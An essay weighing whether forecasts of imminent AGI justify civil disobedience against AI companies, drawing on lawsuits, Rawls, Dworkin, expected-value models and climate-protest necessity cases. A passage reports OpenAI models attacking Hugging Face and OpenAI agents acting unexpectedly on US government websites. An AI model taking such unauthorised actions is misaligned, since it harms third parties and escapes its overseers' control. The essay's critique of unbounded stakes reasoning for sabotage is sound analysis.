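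The nonprofits' legal basis differs from the government's in 1979, when the Atomic Energy Act expressly allowed the government to seek an injunction. The nonprofits rely on a California law against unfair business practices and argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance. To sue under the unfair-practices law, they must also show they have lost money or property, which is presumably why they say they have had to divert resources from other work. In a newsletter analysis of the complaint, *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, Hetzscholdt (2026) finds the evidence of control problems persuasive but the case for this particular injunction "considerably more difficult".

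Florida's suit against OpenAI shows how a fast procedure can turn slow. The state sued in June 2026, but a federal judge did not settle which court would hear the case until mid-September (Dickerson 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). On 28 September, Florida asked for a temporary injunction against the development of new OpenAI models without outside oversight (Walker and Lotz 2026, *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*). More than six weeks later, the court had not ruled on the request, according to *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (Claims Journal 2026). Eight other states sued OpenAI in October, asking among other things for an order against self-improving models unless the company can ensure that they are aligned with human values.

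Six weeks is a long time for an emergency motion but short compared with one to three years. A protester may well be right to think that no judge will freeze five companies under a law about unfair business practices, but that is an objection to the motion's chance of success, not its speed.

### When a law is in time

Timing has three parts. Let *T* be the date on which the harm arrives. For an irreversible harm, this is the last moment at which anyone could still prevent it, which the comparison with the burning house called *H*. Let *L* be the date on which a protective law comes into force, and *d* the lead time that the law then needs before it works. The lawful route is in time when

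*L* + *d* ≤ *T*.

People who compare forecasts with the speed of Congress usually think about *L* and forget *d*. The EU AI Act entered into force in August 2024, but *d* was one year for the duties on general-purpose models and two years for their enforcement. Hashim and colleagues explain that under the SAFE AI Act, the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months to take effect, which they call "a very, very long wait". If Congress passed the bill and Trump signed it on the first day of the new session in January 2027, the delayed measures would take effect in July 2028. Some forecasters expect AI to be able to replace the best human AI researchers before then.

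For a protester with short timelines, the halting power is the part of the bill that matters. But it would protect people only if the Commerce Secretary used it, and the president chooses the Commerce Secretary.

A law also has to cover enough of the world. If a ban in the United States only moved the work abroad, *L* would be the date when the last country that matters brought its own law into force. A law that only delayed AGI would still be useful, because a later *T* would give other countries longer to act.

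### A worked example

Nobody knows *T* or *L*, so the best anyone can do is give each a probability distribution and calculate the probability that the law comes first. The numbers below are illustrative and do not come from any forecaster.

We can divide the future into four periods: by the end of 2027, 2028–29, 2030–35, and later or never. On a short forecast, the chances of the harm arriving in each period are 50%, 20%, 20% and 10%, in that order. On a long forecast, they are 5%, 15%, 30% and 50%. The chances of a protective law coming into force are 10%, 35%, 35% and 20%. We assume for now that the two dates are independent, so knowing one would not change the chances for the other. We also count the law as in time only if it falls in an earlier period than the harm, a crude way of allowing for *d*.

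If the harm arrives in 2028–29, the law is in time only if it came into force by the end of 2027, which has a 10% chance. If the harm arrives in 2030–35, the law has had two periods in which to come first, so the chance is 10% + 35% = 45%. For the last period it is 80%. Weighting these by the short forecast gives

(50% × 0) + (20% × 10%) + (20% × 45%) + (10% × 80%) = 19%.

The same sum on the long forecast gives a 55% chance that a law arrives in time. The premise that a law will come too late is therefore probably true on the short forecast, where the chance of a law arriving in time is about one in five, but more likely false than true on the long forecast.

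Suppose political pressure speeds up the law, so that its chances become 25%, 40%, 25% and 10%. The law's chance of arriving in time then rises by 8 percentage points to 27% on the short forecast, and by 13 points to 68% on the long one.

| If the harm arrives | Law in time at the ordinary pace | Law in time at the faster pace | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| By end-2027 | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| 2028–29 | 10% | 25% | 15 |
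| 2030–35 | 45% | 65% | 20 |
| Later or never | 80% | 90% | 10 |

Speeding up the law helps most if the harm arrives in 2030–35. It helps less if the harm comes later, because the law would probably have been in time anyway. If the harm comes by the end of 2027, which has a 50% chance under the short forecast, no law can help. So short timelines make ordinary legislation look hopeless, but they also weaken the case for any disobedience that works through legislation.

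This depends partly on how the example treats a law and a harm that fall in the same period. A law that came into force in January 2028 would be in time for a harm in December 2029, but the example counts it as too late. If the law instead comes first in half of such ties (leaving out the last period, where "never" makes a tie meaningless), the speed-up gains about 11 points on the short forecast and 12 or 13 on the long one, so the difference nearly vanishes. This amounts to assuming a law with a very short lead time, such as a halting order. Disobedience in support of a law that works on the day it passes keeps much more of its value under short timelines than disobedience in support of a licensing system that needs two years to set up.

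The chance that a law comes in time rises proportionally more on the short forecast, by about two-fifths (from 19% to 27%), than on the longer one, by about a quarter (from 55% to 68%). But a protester who wants to know how much safer people would be should compare percentage points, because on either forecast each point is one more chance in a hundred that a law comes in time.

Disobedience also isn't responsible for the whole gain, because lawful campaigning adds pressure too. If lobbying, lawsuits and permitted marches alone would have produced three-quarters of the speed-up, disobedience adds 2 points on the short forecast and about 3 on the long. For a harm as large as extinction, 2 points would still be worth a great deal of trespassing. But it is hard to know whether the effect is 2 points, zero, or slightly negative, since a blockade could alienate a senator whose vote the bill needs.

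### Alarming events

The assumption of independence is the least realistic part of the example. If dangerous AI is close, weaker systems will probably cause trouble first, which can speed up a law. Suppose that if the harm were to come in 2028–29, earlier trouble would raise the chance of a law by the end of 2027 from 10% to 30%, and nothing else changes. At the ordinary pace, the chance that the law comes in time would then rise from 19% to 23% on the short forecast and from 55% to 58% on the long one.

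Events in 2026 give this some support. OpenAI halted development of its models in July, after disclosure of a cyberattack by its own models on another AI company, Hugging Face. It paused training again in September, hours after disclosing that it was reviewing incidents in which its agents had acted unexpectedly on federal government websites. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported the second pause on 26 September, two days before Florida filed its motion, so the motion cannot have caused the pause. By December, as Hashim and colleagues put it, vague statements from politicians had turned into concrete bills.

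But the company responded to alarm much faster than Congress did. The bipartisan Senate talks stalled within days of OpenAI's second pause. A voluntary pause also lasts only as long as the company wants it to, although any pause that slows the work pushes *T* back a little and leaves more time to pass a law.

Faster AI progress can also make governments less willing to legislate, because it makes AI companies richer and gives governments more reason to fear falling behind a rival. After meeting China's president in September, Trump told reporters that the United States was leading China by a lot and would not be "putting on brakes". If faster AI has this effect, the true chance of a law in time on the short forecast is lower than 19%. An emergency law can pass in a day, but someone has to notice the emergency first, and the worst harm may come with no warning, for example from a system that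 improves itself inside a company before outsiders know that it exists.

An alarming event also makes a blockade less necessary for getting legislators' attention. Legislatures met in 1933 and 2025 without needing one. Drawing attention helps when neglect causes the delay, but in December 2026 several legislative texts are ready and Congress is paying attention to AI. The remaining obstacles are votes and a president's signature, and it is hard to see how blockading an AI company would secure either quickly.

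## Whether a disputed forecast can justify skipping lawful steps

The main objection to skipping lawful steps because of a forecast is that people disagree about the forecast, and lawful procedures exist partly so that no one settles such disagreements alone. A protester may conclude from AI forecasts that no law will come in time, while her neighbour reads the same forecasts and thinks there are decades left. She may be right, but he has no duty to take her word for it. Critics add that many other groups face deadlines, that AI forecasts keep changing, and that knowing a deadline does not establish where lawbreaking should stop.

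### Reasons a neighbour could accept

This reply relies on what philosophers call public justification, the demand that someone who exempts herself from shared rules offer others reasons they could reasonably accept. Rawls builds a version of this into civil disobedience. His protesters appeal to principles of justice that regulate the constitution and that the majority already holds. Rawls thinks that when a judgement rests on disputed theory and statistics, it is hard to keep self-interest and prejudice out of it, and harder still "to convince others of our good faith". He would leave such questions to the political process as long as everyone's equal liberties are secure. In *Political Liberalism* (1993) he extended the demand to facts, arguing that on basic political questions citizens should rely on common sense and on the conclusions of science "when these are not controversial".

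Even forecasters disagree about AI timelines. In 2026, their median dates for roughly comparable milestones were more than twenty years apart, so someone who favours the later date is not being unreasonable.

The protester and her opponent disagree only about the facts, which helps her because she does not have to persuade him that companies should not kill everyone. Segregation was nearly the opposite case, since anyone could see the facts but many white voters resisted the principle of racial equality. The protester therefore easily meets Rawls's demand for shared principles, but not his demand for uncontroversial evidence.

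She can answer that waiting for agreement is also risky. Companies keep training models in the meantime, which is safe only if dangerous AI is far off or somebody will notice it in time, and she can reasonably reject that forecast. It is hard to see how such a disputed forecast could justify exposing everybody to a risk of extinction if hers cannot justify blocking a company's door.

This is a good argument that the present arrangement needs defending as much as the blockade does, but it does not show that she is entitled to change the arrangement herself. Elections and legislation can settle what happens in the meantime without assuming that either forecaster is right. She might reply that no legislature ever voted to build AGI, but that point was stronger before Congress was considering serious bills.

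Her other answer is that AI developers themselves forecast short timelines and publish warnings. Gazetteer SF reported that, on the morning her trial opened, Kaufmyn explained the blockade partly by citing Altman's remark that the worst case for AI is "lights out for all of us". In *Anti-AI sentiment is on the rise*, Nolan (2026) finds it hard to think of another consumer product whose makers have so consistently warned that it might destroy civilisation. A company whose leaders say that AGI is close and could be catastrophic is in a weak position to call a protester unreasonable for believing the same.

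Citing an AI company's own forecast works only against the people who made it. A cleaner kept out of the building by protesters has made no forecast, and neither have most voters. Executives also tend to describe a worst case without saying how likely it is. And a company can accept its own warning and conclude that careful developers should build the technology first. That conclusion is convenient for the company, but a protester needs a separate argument to defeat it.

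### Dworkin on nuclear protest

In 1983 several Western European governments were preparing to take new American nuclear missiles, and protesters were blockading the bases. Ronald Dworkin, an American legal philosopher, discussed the protests that year in a paper for a German Social Democratic Party conference in Bonn, later published in *A Matter of Principle* (1985). Norman's *Civil Disobedience and Nuclear Protest* (1986), a reply with the same title as Dworkin's paper, welcomes his aim of finding a "working theory" that would judge disobedience by the kind of conviction behind it, without first settling who was right about the missiles. Such a theory would be useful to people who disagree about when AGI will arrive.

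Dworkin begins with people whom the law orders to do something they think is wrong. Under the Fugitive Slave Act of 1850, a northerner who found an escaped slave at his door could not lawfully shelter him. Dworkin calls refusal in such a case integrity-based, and he does not ask the northerner to lobby Congress first. The duty to wait is weak here because obeying in the meantime means doing an irreversible wrong himself. He would help send a man back into slavery, and repealing the Act a year later would not help either of them much.

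Justice-based disobedience opposes a majority that is violating other people's rights, as the civil rights movement did. Here Dworkin does expect people to use ordinary politics until it offers no realistic hope, because obeying the law while they campaign does not require them to wrong anyone. After that, he thinks they may break the law to persuade the majority. If persuasion is hopeless too, they may use non-violent means that only make the unjust policy more burdensome to maintain, provided these have a reasonable chance of working and will not make things worse.

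Policy-based disobedience opposes a decision as dangerous or foolish for everyone, including the majority that made it. Dworkin thought most of the missile protests were like this. Such disobedience is harder to justify because judging the common interest is what majority rule is for. Someone who thinks the majority has misjudged its own safety can't claim, as a persecuted minority can, that no majority has the authority to do what this one did. If she makes the policy too burdensome to continue, and does so without changing anyone's mind, she has overruled her fellow citizens on a question that was theirs to decide. Dworkin's essay is one source of the "blackmail" charge recorded in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. He was more open to disobedience that tries to persuade, but doubted that trespassing on a base would help anyone understand something as complicated as nuclear deterrence.

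AI protest looks most like the missile protests. If Stop AI is right, AGI would kill its developers and their families as well, so the group is arguing that the majority has misjudged its own interests.

Most protesters cannot use an integrity-based defence, because no law orders them to build anything. An engineer at an AI company may feel complicit, but she can resign without breaking the law. Dworkin excused the northerner who refused to hand over an escaped slave from waiting because obeying would have meant acting wrongly himself. The finality of extinction therefore does not by itself excuse everybody from waiting. Dworkin treated the nuclear missiles as a dispute about policy, even though a nuclear war would have been about as irreversible as anything can be.

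The better argument for reclassifying AI protest as justice-based is that people have not consented to the danger, especially people abroad, who have no vote in the United States. But an airport also exposes the people under its flight paths to some danger without asking each of them, and few would call that unjust, because the danger is small. Whether AI development is unjust in this way depends on the size of the risk, so the protester has to rely on the disputed forecast again. Winning that argument would still not justify skipping lawful steps, since Dworkin expects justice-based protesters to try ordinary politics, but it would widen the range of things she may do if ordinary politics fails.

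It does help her case that AI companies decided to pursue AGI on their own, whereas in 1983 elected governments had decided to accept the missiles. A blockade of OpenAI therefore does not override an elected government's decision, although it obstructs something that legislators have so far left legal.

Many philosophers reject the line between justice and policy, as Goodin did. The earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry adds that security and stability are legitimate values that can motivate disobedience. If these views are right, AI is a proper subject for civil disobedience. But people would still disagree about what makes them secure, which was Dworkin's difficulty.

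### Other people's deadlines

An activist who helped rescue dogs from Ridglan, a breeder of laboratory beagles, defends the rescue in *MHR's quick takes*, a discussion thread, by comparing it to breaking a car window on a hot day to save a dog inside. Opponents of abortion who chain themselves to a clinic door believe they have only hours to act. If a sincere belief that time is short could excuse people from lawful steps, it would excuse all of these activists. The Direct Action Committee Against Nuclear War, a British group of the late 1950s and early 1960s, faced a similar problem when it argued from conscience. *Citizenship and civil disobedience*, on civilresistance.info, objects that appealing to inner conviction instead of generally agreed principles is "highly arbitrary".

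Kaufmyn said before her trial that she was willing to accept the consequences. That is good evidence of sincerity, which Rawls thought was hard to prove. But going to jail for a cause does not solve this problem, because sincere people go to jail for all kinds of causes, including opposing ones.

A natural requirement is that the forecast rest on evidence other people can check. A forecast meets this requirement if it defines a milestone precisely enough to be scored later, its method is public, and the forecaster has a record of past predictions. The protester should also be able to say what would change her mind. A preacher who predicts the end of the world from a private revelation meets none of these conditions. AI forecasters do fairly well because several publish their forecasting models and grade their old predictions, although Anthropic's redactions hide some of the best recent evidence.

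Forecasts of what follows AGI are harder to check than forecasts of when it will arrive. In *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (2026), David Krueger, a professor of AI at the University of Montreal who founded the nonprofit Evitable, expects AI to surpass human intelligence across the board in about five years unless something changes. He thinks human extinction could then be more likely than not. Readers can check his date in 2031, but no one can check his extinction estimate in time for it to be useful. His five-year timeline also gives less support for skipping lawful steps than it might seem to, because recent AI laws have imposed their first duties in less time than that.

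A claim to urgency needs a principle that other people already hold, as well as evidence they can examine. Anti-abortion protesters outside a clinic have excellent evidence about when the next abortion will take place, but their neighbours reject the belief that it is murder. AI protesters appeal to a principle everyone shares, but their evidence is weak. The hardest rival group to exclude is the one that wants faster AI for the sake of patients, since it also appeals to a shared principle. It would have to show that AI will produce the cures, and when, which is about as speculative as predicting extinction. An AI protester who wants her own forecast taken seriously can ask for that evidence, but she cannot dismiss the group just because it is guessing about the future.

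That leaves the matter of who does the checking. Suppose twenty groups study the same forecasts carefully, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that it must act at once. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one group acts by mistake is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

When any group can act alone, the decision falls to whichever is most alarmed, even if all of them are careful. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse. In practice the groups would read the same few forecasters, so their errors would overlap, and the chance that at least one acts mistakenly would be lower than if they judged independently. But a group that alone thinks the time has come to skip lawful steps should still give some weight to the judgment of others who looked at the same evidence and held back.

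### When the dates move

An exemption that depends on forecasts will start and end as they change. Under a rule that allowed civil disobedience whenever a respected forecaster expected AGI within three years, protesters might have had permission in the spring of 2025, lost it by the winter and regained it in November 2026. Companies, police and protesters could not know what to expect. Some protesters would be on trial for acts that the rule had allowed when they were planning them.

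Each act is best judged by the evidence available when the protester did it. In Uniacke's ambulance example, a driver who reasonably believed that no ambulance was coming did nothing wrong, even if one was round the corner. The same goes for the blockade of February 2025. Forecasters gave later dates at the end of that year and earlier ones a year afterwards, but neither change shows whether the blockade was reasonable when it happened.

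Relying on the current forecast works well for a single afternoon's sit-in, but a campaign lasts long enough for the evidence to change before it ends. Someone who relies on a forecast in March has to check it again in June, and should return to lawful means if the predicted dates have moved later. She can make this commitment more credible by announcing in advance what would make her stop. Waiting until several forecasters have agreed for some months would also be sensible, since a single update can be an error. But a protester with a one-year deadline will not want to spend a quarter of it finding out whether the forecast holds.

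Because forecast dates shift, a protester also has a reason to choose acts she can undo. A sit-in, unlike arson, can be ended the day the forecasts change.

### What a deadline leaves open

Urgency explains why someone cannot wait, but it can apply to almost any act. If a deadline excuses trespass, it might therefore seem to excuse arson too.

The usual answer is that last resort is only one condition on civil disobedience. A protester who meets it, or has an excuse for not meeting it, must still respect limits on violence and harm to bystanders. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies similar limits even to revolution, where any violence must be proportionate and necessary.

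This answer is right about violence but much less convincing about harm. Proportionality compares the harm an act does with the harm it averts. If the harm averted is everyone's death, almost any act looks proportionate, so proportionality fails as a limit in exactly the cases where people feel most desperate. A refusal to attack people is a more reliable limit because it does not depend on this comparison.

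A group also has to decide what counts as violence. Some scholars include all damage to property. Others would let pacifists hammer a warhead's nose cone, because the damage is minor and clearly expresses their message. According to *You can't trust violence*, a post from April 2026, Stop AI counts property damage as violence. The post gives practical reasons for agreeing: the public tends to see it that way, owners may use force to protect their property, and fires can hurt people. A nonviolent group that adopts this definition has ruled out wrecking a data centre, however short its timelines are.

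The group may not keep to its definition. Stop AI says it removed both its founders in 2025. Goldman (2026) writes in *Pause AI and Stop AI* that one of them, Kirchner, had reportedly suggested abandoning non-violence during an internal dispute. The group kept its rule, but the episode suggests that people who think they have very little time will be tempted to reconsider non-violence.

### Disagreement inside the movement

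On 10 April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of Sam Altman's house in San Francisco. About an hour later, police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to smash his way in with a chair. Nolan reports that he had a manifesto warning of human extinction from AI. He had posted on public forums run by Stop AI and another group, Pause AI. Both groups condemned the attack and said he had never been a member. The reporting does not show that either group encouraged him, or that short timelines in particular moved him to act.

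Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has warned about superintelligence for decades, responded that month with an essay called *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*. He argues that people can predict and avoid lawful force, unlike unlawful violence, because lawful force comes from a few known sources with rules that anyone can learn. He wants a treaty that would gather the specialised chips for large AI systems into a limited number of data centres under international supervision, with military force as the final sanction against a country that defied it.

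Yudkowsky's main argument against individual violence is that it would not work. If one company closed, its researchers would go to its competitors and other buyers would take its chips. Preventing one coal power station reduces carbon dioxide emissions a little, but he thinks stopping 5% of AI research would save no one and only delay everyone's death slightly. He also argues that desperation does not make a terrible act effective, just as killing puppies does not cure cancer, however sure a parent is of the diagnosis.

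Yudkowsky's essay is about violence and does not judge sit-ins. His argument counts against a blockade meant to stop AGI by stopping OpenAI, but much less against one meant to win public support for a treaty. He also cites evidence that non-violent movements succeed more often. In remarks quoted in *Eliezer had a response on twitter to the criticism*, he denies that all unlawful force is bad and allows that one could make a case for John Brown, who took up arms against slavery.

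An argument from futility will only dissuade people who accept it. Someone who believes, as Stop AI does in its proposal, that a few people could stop AGI by barricading data centres will think Yudkowsky has his facts wrong. Yudkowsky may also undervalue delay. If a treaty is possible, its supporters need slightly more time, though closing one office for a day would gain them very little.

Pause AI, which Joep Meindertsma founded in Utrecht in 2023, rejects all lawbreaking. According to UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026), Kirchner and Reichstadter met through the group and bonded over the idea of civil resistance, which it does not allow. Holly Elmore, who runs a separate organisation called Pause AI US, told Goldman that she "kicked them out" because they were pushing for civil disobedience that would break the law. She described her own work, which then consisted of a demonstration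 on Capitol Hill and meetings with members of Congress, as "democratic change through democratic means".

By banning all illegal acts, Pause AI gives up the attention that arrests bring. But the ban is easy for volunteers to understand and easy to enforce, and it avoids arguments about whether breaking a lock is violence. There is also little sign that lawful protest has reached its limits. A rally outside Anthropic's office in March 2026 drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*.

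Krueger is closer to Stop AI. At the group's press conference before Kaufmyn's trial, he urged people to take direct, non-violent action immediately and said that AI companies had "put a gun to all of our heads". He was not necessarily calling on people to break the law, since direct action can be legal, as strikes and boycotts usually are, but he was speaking in support of someone who had broken it. Like Yudkowsky, he wants an international ban. Mattila reports in *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?* that Krueger expects governments, especially those of the United States and China, to do most of the enforcing.

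All these people fear extinction and want governments to stop the race, but they disagree about lawbreaking, so a forecast does not settle the question even among those most worried by it. Much of their disagreement is about whether illegal protest would bring a ban closer or discredit the people asking for one.

### How sure a protester has to be

One possible standard of proof is a fixed threshold, under which a protester may act on a forecast only if the evidence makes it, say, more likely than not that the harm will arrive before a law does. This standard is simple, it treats every cause alike, and nobody can lower the bar by describing a more frightening disaster. But the threshold stays the same however bad the disaster would be. Ben, whose case rests on a 3% risk of extinction from AGI by 2030, could never meet it, even though 3% is an appalling chance of killing everyone. By comparison,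 aviation regulators expect designers to keep catastrophic failures to around one in a billion flight hours.

But those regulators have legal authority and apply the same rules to every manufacturer. A 3% risk would be ample reason for a legislature to act, but it is less clearly a reason for one person to break the law, because the most alarmed person can easily be wrong.

The other standard falls as the harm gets more severe and harder to reverse. Let *H* be the size of the harm, *C* the harm that the unlawful act does, and *r* the amount by which the act lowers the probability of *H*. The act passes if

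*r* × *H* > *C*, or equivalently *r* > *C* / *H*.

Irreversible harms get a larger *H*, because nobody can repair the damage or compensate the victims. Stop AI reasons roughly like this when it says it cannot risk being wrong about short timelines, but it considers the probability of the disaster and mostly ignores *r*.

The table illustrates what the standard permits by giving the reduction in risk, in percentage points, that each act would have to exceed. Its figures are invented, including the one unit of harm assigned to a one-day sit-in.

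| Act | Harm done | If *H* is 10,000 | If *H* is 100 million | If *H* is unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-day sit-in | 1 | 0.01 | 0.000001 | Any reduction |
| Destroying a company's servers | 1,000 | 10 | 0.001 | Any reduction |
| Blacking out a city to shut its data centres | 1 million | Never passes | 1 | Any reduction |

Suppose the risk of extinction is 10% and *H* is 100 million. Someone who multiplies the two gets 10 million, compares it with the million units of harm from a blackout, and decides to cut the power. They have wrongly assumed that the blackout would remove the whole risk. If it lowered the risk from 10% to 9.9%, it would avert 100,000 units of harm, a tenth of the harm it would cause.

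If the stakes are unlimited, that correction no longer helps. Cutting the risk by one part in a trillion would justify the blackout, and much worse things too. People can easily arrive at unlimited stakes, for instance by counting every descendant who might ever live or by insisting that survival is worth any sacrifice.

The same calculation can also support the opposite conclusion. A blackout might turn the public against AI regulation and so raise the risk. If the stakes are unlimited, even a one-in-a-trillion chance of that is an overwhelming reason to leave the power on, so the same act is both required and forbidden. Someone who believes that only superintelligence can save humanity from a later catastrophe could use the same calculation to justify sabotaging the regulators.

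The falling standard is still better than a fixed one for small, reversible acts, provided the protester keeps *H* finite and counts only what her act would change. She should also ignore effects too small for anyone to estimate, because a person who wants to act can always imagine that the effect is greater than zero. Some sit-ins could then not be justified as ways of preventing extinction, but a sit-in does so little harm that its value as communication may justify it. The calculation should never be used to justify attacks on people, for the same reason that proportionality was such a weak limit.

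The falling standard applies to lawful steps too, which people who favour it sometimes forget. If the stakes are so high that a slim chance of success justifies a blockade, then a slim chance also justifies a lawsuit, or another meeting with a senator's staff, which harms nobody. A protester who reasons this way has grounds for lobbying and blockading at the same time, and she cannot call lobbying pointless just because its odds are one in fifty. She could skip a lawful step only if the time or money it took would lower the risk more if spent elsewhere. That may well be true in a group of twenty people, but she has to show it for each step she skips, and she cannot do that with a forecast alone.

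## How courts have judged climate activists' claims that time is running out

Climate activists rely on a forecast that is much harder to dispute than any date for transformative AI. Few judges doubt that the planet is warming or that the damage will be severe, so climate trials show how courts treat a claim of urgency when the defendant doesn't have to prove the underlying forecast first. Defendants have still mostly lost, some of them on appeal after winning at trial. Two important appeal victories, both in Washington State, only gave the defendants a right to put their case to a jury.

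The necessity defence requires, among other things, that the harm is imminent and that no reasonable lawful alternative remains. The claim that time is running out bears on both requirements.

### How near the harm has to be

On 22 November 2018, activists dressed for tennis began to play inside a branch of Credit Suisse in Lausanne, Switzerland. They were mocking the tennis champion Roger Federer for taking the bank's sponsorship while it financed fossil fuels. They argued that emissions had to fall within a few years and that ordinary politics would not achieve this. In January 2020, Judge Philippe Colelough acquitted twelve of them of trespass. He accepted that the danger was imminent and found that the stunt was the only effective way to get a response from the bank and attention from the press and the public.

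A cantonal appeal court reversed the acquittal eight months later, that September, and in May 2021 the Swiss Federal Supreme Court upheld the trespass convictions. The federal judges took "imminent" to mean that the danger would occur within hours of the offence. They also held that the defence protects the interests of particular people, not a collective interest such as the environment. A heatwave made worse by emissions might strike anyone, anywhere, so the activists could not identify the people they were protecting.

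A limit of a few hours rules out the closing-window argument, because the judges applied it to the time until the damage occurs, and the activists were arguing about the time left to prevent it. The ship's doctor whose patient will run out of insulin in ten days would also fail the judges' test.

The point about particular people is easier to defend. In the 1990s the same court had accepted that a lasting danger could count as imminent, in the case of a woman who shot her violent husband while he slept. He was not attacking her at that moment, but the danger threatened one identifiable person, and she removed it by shooting him. The tennis match, by contrast, had not made anyone safer from climate change by the time it ended.

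Canadian law is about as strict on timing. In *R. v. Latimer* (2001), the Supreme Court of Canada held that a peril must be "on the verge of transpiring and virtually certain to occur", so a foreseeable or likely peril is not enough. In 2018, protesters were arrested for defying an injunction that protected work on the Trans Mountain oil pipeline near Vancouver. According to Climate Case Chart, a database of climate litigation, the Supreme Court of British Columbia concluded that they had not shown climate change to be an imminent threat, as the necessity defence requires. A judge can accept every finding of climate science and still conclude that no particular disaster was on the verge of happening when the protesters acted.

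The argument that time is running out has a better chance under German law, which treats a danger as present if serious damage is highly likely unless somebody acts soon, even if the damage lies further off. In early 2021 an activist occupied a tree in a small wood beside the railway station in Flensburg, where developers wanted to build a hotel and a car park. The local court acquitted the activist of trespass in November 2022. The judge reasoned that the climate crisis was already a present danger, and that the defence could cover the climate because Germany's constitution commits the state to protecting the natural foundations of life. A higher court reversed the acquittal in August 2023, for reasons that had more to do with lawful procedures than with timing.

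English judges seldom consider the climate evidence. Their leading case, *R v Jones* (2006), arose from attempts to obstruct the invasion of Iraq, including a break-in at an air base to damage vehicles that served American bombers. Cammiss, Hayes and Doherty explain in *Necessity, Non-Violent Direct Activism, and the Stansted 15* that the necessity claims in *Jones* failed because the dangers were unspecified and not imminent, and because the protesters had conventional ways to raise their concerns. They think environmental protesters are liable to fail for the same reasons. In one trial of anti-fracking protesters, the judge withdrew the necessity defence from the jury at the start.

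The Stansted 15 had a much stronger claim that the harm they feared was imminent. On the evening of 28 March 2017, these fifteen activists cut through the fence of Stansted airport, near London, and locked themselves together at the nose wheel of a Boeing 767. The Home Office had chartered the plane to deport 60 people to West Africa that night, and the protest stopped the flight. The activists had obtained the stories of two detainees who feared serious harm, and one defendant told the court that the action had always been about "protecting two specific people we knew about, and two others". They also cited the death of Jimmy Mubenga, who died after guards restrained him on a deportation flight.

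A jury convicted all fifteen in December 2018 of endangering an aerodrome, under a law Parliament had passed to deal with terrorism. In January 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed the convictions because the activists had not done what that law forbids. But it agreed with the trial judge that the jury should not consider necessity. It held that the fifteen had acted politically, not to avert a risk of death or serious injury, and that they should have pursued their claims by conventional means.

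If the detainees were in danger, some of that danger was only hours away and threatened people the activists could name, and a change in the law the following year would have come too late. The case therefore suggests that the distance of the harm is not the main reason English courts reject protesters' defences. A climate activist who could prove that this week was the last chance to act would probably have their defence rejected too.

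The government could fairly reply that the detainees themselves had a fast lawful route, since a judge can halt a removal within hours. Cammiss and colleagues think it is arguable that the conventional routes were not working properly. Several of the people due on the flight were still in Britain years later. That gives their view some support, but it does not show that a court would have refused to help.

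### Whether failed lawful efforts count

On 11 October 2016, Ken Ward cut a chain at a site in Skagit County, Washington, and closed a valve on a pipeline carrying oil from Canada's tar sands. Activists closed valves in three other states the same day. Ward had spent about forty years trying to protect the environment by lawful means. He argued that emissions had to fall at once to avoid the worst of climate change, and that decades of lawful effort had not achieved this.

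The trial judge barred Ward from arguing necessity. One jury failed to agree on a verdict, and a second convicted him of burglary. In April 2019 the Washington Court of Appeals reversed the conviction in *State v. Ward*, holding that the judge had denied him his constitutional right to present a defence. Because Washington's version of necessity does not list imminence as a separate element, much of the argument was about alternatives to breaking the law. Ward had offered evidence that he had tried them for decades without success, and the court thought a jury should decide whether any reasonable one remained. The state's Supreme Court declined to review the ruling.

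In 2021, the Washington Supreme Court considered whether a lawful route that someone has already tried without success still counts as a reasonable alternative. George Taylor, a Lutheran pastor, had stood on a railway line in Spokane in 2016 to block trains carrying coal and oil. He said that lawful efforts to deal with the danger from these trains had failed. A local judge agreed to let him argue necessity, and the county prosecutor asked a higher court to prevent it.

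In July 2021 the Washington Supreme Court ruled for Taylor in *State ex rel. Haskell v. Spokane County District Court*. The court said a defendant can prove he had no reasonable legal alternative by showing that he had tried the legal alternatives, that he had no time to try them, or that a history of futile attempts had shown them to be useless. Taylor had enough evidence for a jury to decide the question.

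The ruling comes closer to the moral versions of last resort than anything in *Schoon*. The sequential reading of last resort requires a protester to have tried an alternative, while a claim of urgency requires that there was no time to try it. Still, a protester who had months to plan a blockade would have to explain to the jury why no lawful step was worth trying in that time.

A federal case from Utah shows why judges may distrust a protester's opinion about which lawful routes are too slow. In December 2008 Tim DeChristopher, a student, bid for oil and gas leases on public land at a government auction and won leases he could not pay for, to keep the land from drilling companies. The court rejected his necessity defence and later sentenced him to two years in prison. Other campaigners had sued over the same auction, and within a month of the sale a federal judge temporarily blocked many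 of the leases. The new Obama administration then withdrew them.

DeChristopher's bids may have helped by disrupting the sale and drawing attention to it. But the lawsuit was quick enough to block many of the leases, and when he bid he could not have known that it would fail. Unlike most climate litigation, it challenged a single decision, with a known date, under existing environmental law, and a court can stop a sale much more easily than it can make a country reduce its emissions.

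British Columbia's courts have taken nearly the opposite view to Washington's. Two of the Trans Mountain protesters appealed, and in September 2020 the province's Court of Appeal found no "air of reality" to their necessity defence (Olijnyk, 2020, *B.C. court's rejection of necessity defence a blow to fighting climate change*). Canadian defendants must show at least an air of reality before a court will consider a defence. After the ruling, Harry Wruck, a lawyer for the environmental charity Ecojustice, said necessity was still open to a climate protester "in the right circumstances".

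The Allard School of Law at the University of British Columbia summarises the province's rulings more harshly. It says the Court of Appeal has held that environmental defenders have many alternatives to breaking the law, including doing nothing while the climate emergency passes a point of no return. According to the school, the court has also held that the defence never covers harm the law authorises, such as a pipeline or the clear-cutting of a forest.

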